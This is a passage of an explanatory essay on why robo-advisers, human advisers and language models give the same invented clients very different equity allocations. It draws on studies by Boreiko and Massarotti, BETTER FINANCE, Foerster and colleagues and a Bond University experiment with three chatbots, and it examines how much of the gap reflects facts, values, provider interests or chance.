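# Why automated financial advisers give the same client different advice, and what the differences reveal about their values

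## How does an automated adviser turn a client's answers into advice?

An automated adviser is software that recommends what a client should do with money. The two widely used kinds are robo-advisers and language models. A robo-adviser gives the client a short online questionnaire and uses fixed rules to match the answers to a ready-made portfolio, or mix of investments. A language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, takes a question in ordinary words and answers in text. Robo-advisers appeared after the 2008 financial crisis as a cheaper alternative to human advisers. Language models came later, but nearly half of retail investors (individuals investing their own money) now use them to interpret financial information, according to survey evidence in *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026), a study from Bond University in Australia.

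The equity share summarizes much of the advice. It is the percentage of a portfolio held in company shares, also called stocks or equities, and is the usual measure of how risky advice is. Shares can lose a lot of value in a bad year, but over long periods they have tended to earn more than bonds, which are loans to governments and companies. A client with $100,000 and an equity share of 60 percent has $60,000 in shares. If share prices fell by 40 percent and nothing else changed, the client would lose $24,000. With an equity share of 90 percent, the loss would be $36,000.

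*Robo-Advising* (Bianchi and Brière, 2021), a review of research on automated advisers, cites a comparison in which the equity share for the same "moderate" investor ranged from 14 to 100 percent across advisers. An invented client, Nora, can help show how that can happen. She is 45, earns $90,000 a year, has $100,000 in a retirement account and hopes to stop working at 65. At each step in turning her answers into advice, somebody at the provider, the company that builds or runs the adviser, has made a choice that Nora probably never notices.

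### Nora and the robo-adviser

A robo-adviser needs to know both Nora's risk tolerance, which is how much risk she says she is willing to take, and her risk capacity, which is how much loss she could bear given her age, income, wealth and goals. The two are easy to confuse, but someone who is comfortable with risk and has no savings has high tolerance and low capacity.

The provider has to decide what to ask. Wealthfront (2024), a large American robo-adviser that publishes its method in unusual detail, asks a handful of questions, compared with the 25 or so it says many financial advisers use. It needs only a few because its software projects Nora's saving rate and income growth from her age and current pay. Bianchi and Brière note that some providers use the client's goal to set the time horizon, while others let the client name a goal but leave it out of the calculation. Few providers count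 savings that the client keeps elsewhere.

The wording of the questions also matters. Many robo-advisers ask clients to rate their own appetite for risk, for instance on a scale from 1 to 10, but two clients with the same appetite may choose different numbers. The European Union's securities regulator, ESMA, tells firms in its *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* (2023) to ask instead what loss a client would accept over a given period. The choice of questionnaire alone can change a client's risk profile. In a 2010 experiment that Bianchi and Brière describe, Marinelli and Mazzoli sent three questionnaires used by banks to 100 potential investors, and only 23 percent had a consistent risk profile across all three.

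Wealthfront next scores Nora's willingness and capacity to take risk separately. If she accepts a big gamble in one answer and refuses a small one in another, her willingness score drops below the weighted average of her answers, because the company treats inconsistency as a sign of lower risk tolerance. Her capacity score depends on whether, and by how much, her projected retirement income exceeds her projected spending. Wealthfront then combines the two into a risk score between 0.5 and 10, giving more weight to the more cautious one.

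Suppose Nora's answers give her 8 for willingness and 4 for capacity. A plain average of the two scores gives 6. A rule that puts 70 percent of the weight on the lower score (an illustrative figure) gives 5.2, and a rule that takes only the lower score gives 4.

The score leads to a model portfolio. Wealthfront has twenty for retirement accounts, one for each half-point on the scale, and it finds them with a method called mean-variance optimization, which goes back to the economist Harry Markowitz in 1952. In symbols, the task is to

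maximize μ′w, subject to w′Σw = σ², w ≥ 0 and weights that add up to 1.

Here w is the list of weights, the fractions of the money that go into each type of investment. μ is the list of returns the provider expects from them after fees and taxes. Σ records how much each type swings in value and how closely the types move together. σ is the target volatility, a measure of how much the whole portfolio's return varies from year to year. For each level of risk, the software looks for the mix with the highest expected return.

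Of these inputs, Nora supplies only the level of risk, through her score. Wealthfront estimates expected returns by blending the returns that would make today's global market portfolio the best choice for a representative investor with forecasts from its own statistical model. It also assumes that money in a retirement account will stay there for 30 years, although Nora plans on 20. It caps US stocks at 45 percent of any portfolio and most other types of investment at 35 percent, to stop the optimization from putting everything into a few of them.

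Other robo-advisers may not optimize at all. In a 2018 survey of 219 robo-advisers, summarized by Bianchi and Brière, Beketov and colleagues found that 40 percent used Markowitz's method or a variant of it, 27 percent picked from a pre-set grid of sample portfolios, and 14 percent kept the portfolio weights constant.

The last step is to choose products for the portfolio. Wealthfront uses exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which trade like shares and mostly copy a market index at low cost. It compares them on price, how closely they follow their index, how easily they trade, and whether the fund company lends out the fund's holdings and keeps the proceeds. The cheapest fund is often not the best on the other criteria, so Wealthfront has to weigh them against each other. Nora then receives a list of specific funds, with the percentage of her portfolio that goes into each.

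### Nora and the language model

Now suppose Nora types the same facts into a chatbot and asks how to invest. The chatbot can answer without using a risk score or a table of portfolios.

The provider first trained the model on a huge body of text, adjusting it until it became good at predicting how a passage continues. Whoever chose that text probably wasn't considering how much Nora should hold in equities. The Bond University researchers argue that a model's advice reflects the dominant patterns of advisory writing in its training data. If so, the model can recommend a rule of thumb to Nora because many financial writers repeat it, whether or not it suits her.

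The model was then trained on preferred answers, a stage called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compared or rated sample replies, and the provider used their ratings to make the model more likely to give the kind of reply they favored. The provider chose the raters and told them what to reward. *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* warns that models can pick up the raters' cultural assumptions. In financial advice, this might mean that if raters tend to like replies that dwell on possible losses, the model becomes more cautious even though no one wrote a rule about shares.

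The model also follows written instructions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, separates fixed rules from defaults that users or developers can override. A developer here is the operator, a business that builds its own product on the model. When instructions conflict, OpenAI's take priority, then the developer's, then the user's. A bank could build a savings assistant on the model and instruct it to discuss only the bank's funds, or never to name a percentage. Within OpenAI's limits, those instructions would outrank Nora's, and she would not normally see them.

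The prompt, the message Nora writes, is the only part she controls. A robo-adviser asks every client the same questions, but a chatbot leaves her to decide what to mention. If she forgets her mortgage, the model has to ask about it or advise her without knowing about it. Researchers usually remove this freedom. The Bond University team gave the model nine facts about each client in a standard format, including risk tolerance, time horizon, income and type of employment, and had it pick one of three portfolios, with 30, 60 or 90 percent in equities. They concede that real investors give partial or ambiguous information, in no fixed order.

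The reply involves chance. The model assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of text, the software draws one, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. Nora could therefore ask the same question twice and get different answers. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the most likely fragments. The Bond University researchers used the default temperature, which they could have changed only for Google's model.

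A provider could also train its model to decline to answer and send Nora to a human professional. In the Bond University tests, all three models gave a recommendation every time.

### Facts and values

Some of these choices are factual assumptions, which can turn out right or wrong. Others are value judgments about what matters and how much, and facts alone do not settle them.

How much share prices will swing is a factual matter. Suppose two robo-advisers both want Nora's portfolio to have a volatility of 10 percent. To keep the arithmetic short, let both use only shares and bonds, assume that the two move independently, and put the volatility of bonds at 5 percent. The weights then have to satisfy

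(weight of shares × volatility of shares)² + (weight of bonds × 5%)² = (10%)².

If the first provider estimates the volatility of shares at 16 percent, it recommends that Nora hold 61 percent of her portfolio in shares. If the second estimates 20 percent, it recommends 48 percent. The providers have the same aim for her but disagree about the stock market, and later returns will show whose estimate was closer.

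The rule for combining Nora's 8 and her 4 is harder to classify. Wealthfront favors the more cautious number on the factual grounds that people overstate their tolerance for risk, and that a client whose portfolio is too volatile is more likely to sell when the market falls. Even if this is true, somebody still has to decide how far to protect Nora from a risk she says she wants to take, and how to weigh a frightening year at 50 against a smaller pension at 70. The formula therefore combines a factual claim with a value judgment, which better data on investors could inform but not settle.

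### Whom the adviser serves

The adviser may have to serve its provider's interests as well as Nora's, and the provider can earn more from some recommendations than from others. If the adviser is a language model, a separate operator may also have its own products to sell.

Regulators also require advice to be suitable, which means it must fit the client's circumstances, goals and willingness to take risk. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2016) sets three tests for this. The investment must meet the client's objectives, including her risk tolerance; she must be financially able to bear the risks; and she must have the experience and knowledge to understand them. A firm that gives advice through software has the same responsibility as any other. In the United States, the SEC (2017), the federal securities regulator, likewise treats robo-advisers as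 registered investment advisers with suitability obligations.

These tests rule out some portfolios, but more than one can pass. Equity shares of 50 and 65 percent could both be suitable for Nora, and European firms are free to design their own questionnaires. Within the range the law allows, her advice depends on the provider's choices.

### Comparing advisers from the outside

Nora can inspect very little of this. According to Bianchi and Brière, robo-advisers rarely disclose how they estimate risk, and even more rarely disclose the returns they expect. Wealthfront is one of the few exceptions. Disclosure would help less with a language model, because its advice comes from a vast number of numerical settings that nobody can read like a rulebook.

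A cross-provider audit tests advisers from the outside. The auditor writes a client profile, which is the set of facts and answers about a client that an adviser is given, sends it unchanged to advisers from several providers, and compares their advice. Advice from a single provider is hard to judge. For example, a 60 percent equity share looks neither cautious nor bold until another adviser recommends 30 percent for the same person. Because every adviser receives the same profile of Nora, any difference in the advice must come from the advisers, whether from their assumptions, their values, their providers' interests or chance.

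The auditor can also repeat a profile to see how much of the difference is chance, and change the facts about the client to see what each adviser responds to. *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* did both. It gave each of 1,000 profiles five times to each of GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, and collected 15,000 recommendations. This required no knowledge of how the models work inside.

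But the auditor sees only the final allocations. The two robo-advisers above put 61 and 48 percent of Nora's money in shares because they disagreed about how much share prices swing. Suppose instead that both estimate share volatility at 16 percent, but the second provider is more worried about losses on her behalf and aims for a portfolio volatility of 8.1 percent, where the first aims for 10. Nora would get the same 61 and 48 percent, so the auditor can't tell from the allocations alone whether the providers disagree about the market or about how much risk she should take.

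## How far do robo-advisers disagree about the same client?

In 2019, Boreiko and Massarotti filled in the online questionnaires of 53 robo-advisers as three invented investors. Their paper, *How Risk Profiles of Investors Affect Robo-Advised Portfolios* (2020), reports that the recommended share of equities for one "moderate" investor ranged from 14 to 100 percent. They started with 84 services in Germany and the United States, then dropped those that served only businesses or a restricted group, had headquarters elsewhere, or asked for a social security number. That left 28 German and 25 American services, which gave 159 recommendations.

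All three investors are 48-year-old men with a high school diploma and a job in logistics. Each earns about $64,000 a year and wants to put about $6,400 a year towards retirement. The conservative one is married with dependents, has a low risk tolerance and wants to keep losses small. The moderate one is married without dependents and has a medium risk tolerance. The aggressive one is single, has a high risk tolerance and wants the highest return he can get.

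| Invented investor | Average equity share | Standard deviation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 35% | 28 points | 0% | 100% |
| Moderate | 56% | 23 points | 14% | 100% |
| Aggressive | 73% | 23 points | 18% | 100% |

The standard deviation measures how far a typical recommendation lies from the average. For the moderate investor, one standard deviation below the average is 33 percent in equities and one above is 79 percent. On a $100,000 portfolio like Nora's, those two recommendations differ by $46,000 in equities, and many of the services were further apart than that.

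The average allocation to shares rises with the client's appetite for risk, so as a group the services do respond to the client. But the ranges overlap almost completely. At least one service put the conservative man's whole portfolio in shares, and at least one put only 18 percent in shares for the man who wanted the highest return. Of the three clients, the conservative investor received the most varied advice, although he most wants to avoid losses.

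### How much depends on the client

Boreiko and Massarotti then used regression, a statistical method, to estimate how much of the variation in equity share was associated with other factors. The type of client alone accounted for 28 percent of it.

The figures in the table are enough to check this. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The three client averages (35, 56 and 73) have a variance of about 242, which is the part that comes from differences between the clients. Within each client type, the variance is the square of the standard deviation, so 784, 529 and 529, or 614 on average. That is the part that comes from services giving the same man different advice. The client's share of the total is then

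242 / (242 + 614) = 0.28.

The remaining 72 percent is disagreement between services about the same client.

The researchers tried to explain that remainder by adding facts about the services. Adding the country raised the explained share from 0.28 to 0.37, because American services recommended about 18 percentage points more in equities than German ones. Adding the number of model portfolios each service offers, seven on average, made no difference, so crude fitting by services with only a few portfolios doesn't seem to be why the advice varies.

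Adding the mix of products on each service's menu to the regression raised the explained share the most, to 0.58. If two services are alike except that one has 10 percentage points more of its products in equities and 10 fewer in bonds, the regression predicts that the one with more equity products will recommend about 7 points more in equities. The predicted difference is about 12 points for the conservative investor alone and between 2 and 3 for the aggressive investor. Including the product mix also shrinks the gap between the two countries to about 8 points.

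### What the product mix measures

Boreiko and Massarotti call the product mix "expertise" and suggest that services steer clients towards the assets they know best. However, they calculate it only by counting funds, so a service with 20 funds, 12 of which hold shares, has an equity expertise of 0.6 regardless of how skilled its managers are.

The same count has other possible explanations. The people who run the service may believe that shares are the best investment for almost everyone, and choose which funds to offer accordingly. Or the company may earn more on share funds than on bond funds. Boreiko and Massarotti drew their hypothesis partly from a warning by the researchers Baker and Dellaert that firms might program robo-advisers to recommend the products with the highest margins. But they had no data on what each service earned from each product, so their regression cannot show whether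 self-interest played a part.

Another possible explanation is that the portfolios determine the menu, because a robo-adviser picks funds to fill its model portfolios. If its designers have decided that most clients should hold a lot of shares, they will need more share funds and fewer bond funds, and the count will predict the advice without having caused it. In both countries, the sample included a service that offered only share products. Such a service has no bond fund to offer a cautious client, which may partly explain why the menu matters so much more for the conservative investor than for the aggressive one. The step from 0.37 to 0.58 therefore helps predict which services recommend more shares, but does little to explain why they do.

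The invented men are 48 and saving for retirement, yet their profile gives an investment horizon of three to five years. A service that asks for the horizon directly would treat the client as needing the money in his early fifties, and would tend to keep it out of shares. A service that works out the horizon from his age and goal would use one of nearly two decades. Bianchi and Brière noted that providers differ in which method they use. Two services with identical rules about time and risk could therefore have sent the same man very different portfolios because only one asked for his horizon. This probably explains some of the spread in the table, but the published figures don't show how much.

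### Other clients and later years

Robo-advisers also disagree widely about clients with more coherent profiles. In 2015 the research firm Cerulli Associates compared what seven robo-advisers recommended to a 27-year-old saving for retirement, whose age and goal both point to a long horizon. The recommended equity share ranged from 51 to 90 percent, according to Boreiko and Massarotti. This range is narrower than those in their own study, but that study covered 53 services, and a larger sample is more likely to include extreme recommendations.

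In 2023, Amy Arnott of the investment research firm Morningstar compared robo-advisers' recommendations for two investors with moderate risk tolerance. One was 30 and wanted a down payment on a house in seven years, and the other was 40 and would retire in 25 years. ThinkAdvisor's *Robo Portfolios Vary Widely for Same Client Profile* (2023) reports that Merrill's service recommended 91 percent in equities for the house buyer, while E-Trade's recommended 44 percent. For the retirement saver, SigFig recommended 87 percent and E-Trade again recommended 44 percent.

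E-Trade, Merrill and two of the other five services each gave both investors the same portfolio, even though one investor needed the money 18 years later than the other. Arnott wrote that this "doesn't really make sense" and guessed that these services give more weight to risk tolerance than to time. If so, E-Trade and Merrill both ignored the time horizon, yet their portfolios were still 47 points apart, so they must have differed widely on what a moderate investor should hold.

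The longest series of comparisons comes from BETTER FINANCE, a European association that represents individual investors. Its researchers pose as customers to see what advice they get, a method they call mystery shopping. BETTER FINANCE's *Robo Advice Report 2018* (2018) concluded that the recommendations were, on the whole, sufficiently personalized. Yet the head of financial planning at a British professional body pointed out in International Adviser, a trade publication, that the equity share for a single client profile ranged from 20 to 80 percent that year. In BETTER FINANCE's *Robo advice 2021 Report* (2021), the advice to one of the clients ranged from a portfolio labeled "safety oriented" to one with a risk rating of 9 out of 10.

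The researchers have used the same two clients since 2018. The "millennial" is 30, has €10,000 and wants to buy a property in five years. He knows a lot about finance, describes himself as an aggressive investor and wants to hold shares. The "baby boomer" is 50, has €100,000 and is saving for retirement over 20 years. She is more cautious and would sell if her investments suddenly lost 20 percent.

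BETTER FINANCE's *Robo-Advisors* (2023) reports what 16 services in ten countries recommended to a millennial and a baby boomer in 2022. The recommended equity share ranged from 23 to 100 percent for the millennial, with an average of 56, and from 0 to 95 percent for the baby boomer, with an average of 46.

The services even disagreed about which of the two clients should have a higher percentage in shares. Nine recommended a higher percentage for the millennial, five recommended a higher one for the baby boomer, and two recommended the same for both. One service recommended only shares for the millennial and only bonds for the baby boomer. Another recommended 40 percent in shares for the millennial and 95 percent for the baby boomer.

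Of the two clients, the man wants to take risks but lacks the time to recover from a bad year, while the woman has the time but doesn't want the risk. A service that gives priority to willingness to take risks will recommend more shares for him, and one that gives priority to time will recommend more for her. This probably explains the different advice, but outsiders can't check because BETTER FINANCE doesn't disclose which service gave which answer and few of the services publish their rules.

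BETTER FINANCE also ran both clients through a model questionnaire from a group of academics, which gave an equity share of 60 to 100 percent for the millennial and 35 to 75 percent for the baby boomer. Only five of the 16 services recommended an equity share within the millennial's range, and eight did so for the baby boomer. BETTER FINANCE warns against treating the model as the right answer, which seems wise, because putting at least 60 percent in shares is debatable when the client needs the money in five years.

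Nine of the services appear in the reports from year to year (eight of them in 2018), so we can check whether they have converged.

| Year | Millennial, lowest to highest equity share | Baby boomer, lowest to highest equity share |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 36–87% | 20–80% |
| 2019 | 30–84% | 28–90% |
| 2020 | 22–84% | 22–90% |
| 2021 | 30–84% | 22–90% |
| 2022 | 23–84% | 22–84% |

The highest and lowest recommended equity shares differed by at least 50 percentage points in every year, for both clients. Some services also changed their own advice a great deal. One cut the millennial's equity share from 75 percent in 2018 to 23 percent in 2022, while another kept it at 84 percent for four consecutive years. The client was the same throughout, so a real person in his position could have received very different advice from the same company depending on the year he signed up.

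The reports also show that the services use different forecasts. In 2022, one recommended 46 percent in equities for the millennial and projected growth of 1.9 percent a year. Another recommended 50 percent and projected 5.2 percent. Over his five years, €10,000 would grow to about €11,000 on the first forecast and €12,900 on the second, despite almost the same split between shares and bonds. Fees may explain some of the gap, since only some services deduct them from their projections, but a gap that large suggests that the companies also disagree about the facts.

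All of these figures describe the market between 2015 and 2023, and it has changed since. Morningstar's *2025 Robo-Advisor Report* (2025) found only one remaining robo-adviser without access to a human adviser, and reported that established financial companies had taken over and refined the idea. Many clients now get a mix of software and human advice, so it matters how consistent human advisers are.

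### How human advisers compare

Human advisers are not very consistent either. *Retail Financial Advice* (Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues, 2017) used the records of four Canadian financial firms, with over 10,000 advisers and 800,000 clients. What the firms knew about a client, including age, income, occupation, investment horizon, financial knowledge and risk tolerance, explained 12 percent of the variation in the equity share of clients' portfolios. The adviser's identity alone explained 22 percent, and the two combined explained 30 percent.

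Clients with the lowest risk tolerance had 40 percent of their portfolios in equities on average, and those with the highest had 80 percent. But moving from an adviser at the 25th percentile (more cautious than three quarters of advisers) to one at the 75th raised a client's equity share by 20 percentage points. In the working-paper version of the study, Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues (2014) estimated that a client's risk tolerance would have to go from "low to moderate" to "high" for the same increase.

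To test whether advisers influence their clients' portfolios or just attract clients who think like them, Foerster and colleagues looked at clients who had to change advisers because theirs had died, retired or resigned. These clients' portfolios moved away from what the old adviser's clients held and towards what the new adviser's clients held, which is hard to explain if the advisers were only following their clients' wishes. In the working paper, advisers' own investments were the best predictor of what their clients held. Foerster and colleagues suggest that advisers may project their own preferences and beliefs onto their clients.

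The 12 percent for human advisers and the 28 percent for robo-advisers are not comparable, so they don't show that robo-advisers tailor their advice more closely to the client. Boreiko and Massarotti designed three very different investors, and the more clients differ, the more of the variation they explain. Real clients are more alike, and about half of those in the Canadian data called their risk tolerance moderate. The Canadian figures also describe what clients actually held, which depends on whether they took the advice and on what the market did afterwards.

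*What Stock Allocations Do Advisors Recommend* (Aubry and Yin, 2025) comes closer to a fair comparison because it gave human advisers identical invented clients. In a 2024 survey, 400 American advisers recommended a portfolio for a retired couple, both 65 and in good health, with $350,000 to invest, a house without a mortgage and a moderate risk tolerance. The average equity share was 48 percent, with a standard deviation of 18 points. For an otherwise identical couple with a low risk tolerance, the average was 30 percent, with a standard deviation of 19 points.

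For robo-advisers, the standard deviations were 23 points for the moderate investor and 28 for the conservative one. On these figures, robo-advisers' recommendations vary more than human advisers' do, especially for cautious clients. I would not rely on the size of the gap, because the couple's profile is fuller than the 48-year-old's and leaves no doubt about the investment horizon, and all the advisers work in one country. But I see no sign here that automation has made advice more uniform.

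Aubry and Yin also looked for what sets the human advisers apart. Advisers who earned all their pay from fees on the assets they managed recommended about 15 points more in shares than those who earned none that way, although this correlation doesn't prove self-interest. Advisers who often start by securing a guaranteed income for essential spending recommended about 10 points less in shares. The extra return advisers expected from shares and how risky they considered them did not predict their recommendations. All these factors together explained only 16 percent of the variation in what the advisers recommended for the same couple.

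## How far do language models disagree about the same client?

The three language models in the Bond University study all recommended the same portfolio for 72.9 percent of the 1,000 clients. For the other 27.1 percent, the share of the client's money that would go into equities depended on the model.

### One thousand clients, three portfolios

*Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* describes a conjoint experiment, which varies many facts about a client at once to measure how much each one affects the advice. The facts were age, risk tolerance, time horizon, goal, income, family situation, type of employment, gender and ethnicity. The first seven had three possible values each, gender had two and ethnicity had four, giving 3⁷ × 2 × 4 = 17,496 possible clients. The researchers drew 1,000 of them at random, keeping the facts independent of each other. High earners, for example, were no more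 likely than low earners to be aggressive investors, so a regression can separate the effect of income from the effect of risk tolerance.

The prompt told the model to act as a financial adviser and described the client in a few sentences. One client was Michael Anderson, a self-employed 28-year-old who earned $300,000 a year, had an aggressive risk tolerance and wanted a house deposit in five years. He had $200,000 to invest. Only the client's name hinted at ethnicity, so other clients were called Keisha Washington, Mei Wang or Carlos Rodriguez. The model had to pick one of three portfolios:

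| | Portfolio A | Portfolio B | Portfolio C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity share | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| Expected return per year | 5.5% | 7.0% | 9.0% |
| Volatility | 6% | 11% | 16% |
| Largest past loss | 16% | 34% | 50% |

The prompt included all these figures, and the fees were the same for all three portfolios. The models therefore didn't need to forecast returns, which is one of the things robo-advisers disagree about. The prompt also instructed the models not to refuse or send the client to another adviser, so the fact that all three models answered every time is weak evidence that they would answer a real client.

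The short menu in the Bond University test can hide disagreement between models or exaggerate it. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Nandi, 2026) let seven models name a stock allocation for 800 real household profiles, and the models advised clients unwilling to take any risk to hold about 4 percent in stocks. The lowest possible answer in the Bond University test was 30 percent, so two models that would have recommended 0 and 30 percent to a very cautious client would both have picked Portfolio A. But if one model would recommend 44 percent and another 46, and each picks the nearest portfolio, their recommendations end up 30 points apart.

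### How often the models agree

The researchers collected the first of the five answers to each profile on 8 May 2026 and the other four on 28 May. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same answer all five times for 91.5 percent of the profiles, GPT 5.5 for 89.2 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 for 83.0 percent. No model switched between Portfolio A and Portfolio C on the same profile. More than nine tenths of the variation in each model's recommendations came from differences between clients, and the rest from differences between repeats.

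Nandi's models were about as consistent, although they could recommend any percentage. When given the same prompt twice, they changed their recommended stock share by 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

The Bond University researchers compared the models using each model's most common answer for each client profile. GPT and Gemini agreed on 94.2 percent of the profiles, Gemini and Claude on 77.2 percent, and GPT and Claude on 74.4 percent. Any two of Gemini's own answers to the same profile matched 95.8 percent of the time, so GPT and Gemini were nearly interchangeable on this test. The 94.2 and 95.8 percent figures are not strictly comparable, though, because taking the most common of five answers removes some of the random variation.

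The published figures also show that when the three models were not unanimous, Claude was usually the one that differed. Out of 1,000 clients, GPT and Gemini disagreed on 58, Gemini and Claude on 228, and GPT and Claude on 256. These counts add up to 542, exactly twice the 271 clients on whom the models were not unanimous. A client adds two to the total if one model differs from the other two, and three if all three differ, so no client got three different answers. The counts therefore imply that Claude was the odd one out for 213 of the 271 clients, GPT for 43 and Gemini for 15.

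When Claude disagreed with GPT or Gemini, it nearly always recommended the riskier portfolio. Its portfolio was riskier than GPT's for 253 clients and safer for 3, and riskier than Gemini's for 215 and safer for 13. If the disagreements were due to chance alone, they would go both ways about equally often.

| Model | Portfolio A | Portfolio B | Portfolio C | Average equity share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
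| GPT 5.5 | 48.7% | 31.9% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.1% | 30.8% | 22.1% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27.8% | 49.8% | 22.4% | 58% |

Claude recommended the riskiest portfolio about as often as Gemini did, so its higher average in the last column comes from giving Portfolio B to clients who would have received Portfolio A from the other two models. Some of these clients must have called themselves conservative. The researchers drew the profiles at random, so about a third should have had a conservative risk tolerance, but Claude recommended Portfolio A to only 27.8 percent of all clients.

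A client with $200,000 would hold $60,000 in equities under Portfolio A and $120,000 under Portfolio B. If the largest past loss happened again, the client would lose $32,000 under Portfolio A and $68,000 under Portfolio B.

### Large gaps for borderline clients

Most clients get the same portfolio from every model, but the rest get portfolios whose equity shares differ by at least 30 percentage points. Averaging over all clients makes the disagreement look smaller, with an average equity share of 51 percent for one model and 58 percent for another.

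The researchers used a logistic regression to estimate how each fact about the client affects the recommendation. It works with odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If p is the chance that a model recommends Portfolio C, then

ln(p / (1 − p)) = c + b₁ + b₂ + … + b₉.

Here c is a constant for the model, and each b is the amount that one of the nine facts adds or subtracts. A fact with a large positive b makes riskier advice more likely.

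To illustrate the estimates, the researchers chose a client close to the border between two portfolios. Like Nora, he is 45 and saving for retirement, but he has a 30-year horizon and earns $300,000. He is a single, salaried white man with no dependents and a moderate risk tolerance. The estimated chance that he gets Portfolio C is 4% with GPT, 37% with Gemini and 17% with Claude.

GPT and Gemini, the two models that agree about 94.2 percent of all clients, are therefore the furthest apart on this one. The odds explain how both can be true. For this client, the odds of Portfolio C are about 14 times as high with Gemini as with GPT. Now apply the same ratio to a cautious client whose chance of getting Portfolio C from GPT is 1 in 10,000. With Gemini it would be about 14 in 10,000, and both models would almost always recommend something safer. A big difference between two models can thus stay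 invisible for clients whose answers are clear-cut, and show up only near a border. (The real ratio varies from client to client, because the models also weigh the facts differently.)

The 0.37 is an estimate from the pattern across all the profiles, not the share of conversations in which Gemini would recommend Portfolio C to this man. Gemini usually gives the same answer when it is given the same profile again, so he might well get the same portfolio every time, but the estimate can't tell us which one.

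The difference could matter a lot to him. By the prompt's figures, ignoring fees, $200,000 would grow over 30 years to about $1.5 million in Portfolio B and about $2.7 million in Portfolio C, but Portfolio C could lose half its value along the way.

The number of real investors near a border depends on the mix of investors. In parts of the data, the models always recommended Portfolio A to clients with a conservative risk tolerance, regardless of the rest of their profile. These easy cases raise the overall agreement. About a third of the clients in the experiment had each level of risk tolerance, whereas about half of the real clients in the Canadian study of human advisers called their tolerance moderate. If moderate clients are the harder cases, the three models would probably agree less often about a realistic mix of clients than about these 1,000.

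### Goals and age

Risk tolerance and time horizon affected the advice most in all three models. The models mostly agreed on which way each financial fact should shift the advice, but differed on how much. An income of $300,000 rather than $50,000 multiplied the odds of a riskier portfolio by 10 with GPT, 5.2 with Gemini and 2.8 with Claude.

The models disagreed even on whether to recommend more or less risk when a client was saving for education instead of retirement. The education goal multiplied the odds of a riskier portfolio by 0.31 with GPT and by 0.18 with Gemini, but by 2.95 with Claude. If a client saving for retirement had an even chance of getting the riskier of two portfolios, changing only the goal to education would lower that chance to 24 percent with GPT and 15 percent with Gemini, and raise it to 75 percent with Claude.

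The time horizon is the same in both cases, so the models are responding to the goal itself. There are sensible arguments for being more cautious with either goal. Tuition comes due on a fixed date, while a worker whose savings fall short can sometimes retire later. But a family can borrow for education and not for retirement. The experiment cannot show whether the models' answers reflect anything like these arguments. All three models were more cautious about a house deposit than about retirement, though the difference was small for Claude.

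Age also affected every model, even with the time horizon held fixed. This table shows the estimated chance of Portfolio C for the borderline client at three ages:

| Age | GPT 5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 9% | 55% | 26% |
| 45 | 4% | 37% | 17% |
| 62 | 2% | 35% | 5% |

Gemini becomes more cautious between ages 28 and 45 and then hardly changes, while Claude changes most between 45 and 62. As a result, the gap between them for this man grows from 20 percentage points at 45 to about 29 at 62. GPT's caution grows fairly steadily when measured in odds, although its percentages are too small for this to be obvious.

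The researchers use goals-based investing as their standard, under which age should not matter once the adviser knows the client's horizon, goal and risk tolerance. They still consider extra caution with older clients defensible, because a 62-year-old has fewer years left to live than a 28-year-old, even if both have a 30-year horizon. They suggest that the models may have learned this caution from the large amount of writing about protecting money near retirement, or from human raters who penalized risky advice to older people. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

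### Gender and ethnicity

The published study reports that Claude gave women slightly riskier portfolios than otherwise identical men, and that Gemini gave non-white clients slightly safer ones than white clients. With Claude, women's odds of getting a riskier portfolio were 1.44 times men's. With Gemini, the odds were 0.69 times those of white clients for Black clients, 0.67 times for Asian clients and 0.63 times for Hispanic clients. Gemini had a 37 percent chance of recommending Portfolio C to the borderline client if he had a white-sounding name, and a 27 to 29 percent chance otherwise.

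The researchers found no significant effect of gender or ethnicity for GPT, but they could have missed a small one. The smallest effect their design had an 80 percent chance of detecting for GPT was an odds ratio of 1.51 for gender and about 1.77 for each ethnic group. An odds ratio of 1.77 turns an even chance of the riskier portfolio into a 64 percent chance, so GPT could treat clients from two ethnic groups quite differently near the border between two portfolios without the test detecting it. For Claude, the smallest detectable effects were lower, at 1.30 for gender and about 1.45 for ethnicity.

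These limits make the contrast between the models less clear. GPT's estimate for Hispanic clients was 0.72, not far from Gemini's 0.63. Only Gemini's was statistically significant, but this is not evidence that the two models treat Hispanic clients differently. A separate regression on all three models found no significant difference between them in how they respond to gender or ethnicity.

The findings on this point also changed within a month. The first version of *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor*, posted on 14 May, reported that neither gender nor ethnicity had a significant influence and that marital status affected only GPT. The researchers had then collected only the first of the five answers to each profile. The June version, based on all five answers, added the gender effect for Claude and the ethnicity effect for Gemini, and reported that marital status affected all three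 models.

The new data consisted of four more answers about each of the same 1,000 clients, and most of those answers were the same as the first. The regressions for the individual models count all the answers as 5,000 observations. This probably makes the results look more certain than they are, because a fifth identical answer about Keisha Washington adds very little information about how a model treats Black women in general.

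Claude's gender effect is 0.365 on the regression's logarithmic scale, with a margin of error of about 0.18 either way. In the extreme case where the repeats add no information, the true margin would be √5 times as wide, or about 0.41, and the effect could be zero. Gemini's ethnicity effects would become equally uncertain. The true margins are probably somewhere between these extremes, so both models' effects need a test with new clients. The differences in overall caution, and in the response to risk tolerance, horizon, goals and age, appear in both versions and are much more secure.

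### Seven free chatbots

A smaller experiment was closer to how people use chatbots at home. Cude, Nicolini and Chatterjee (2026) asked ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity three questions about household finance, then changed the race or gender of the person in the prompt. According to Quartz (2026), they used the free version of each chatbot and sent all the prompts within one week in August 2025. The prompts did not restrict the form of the answers.

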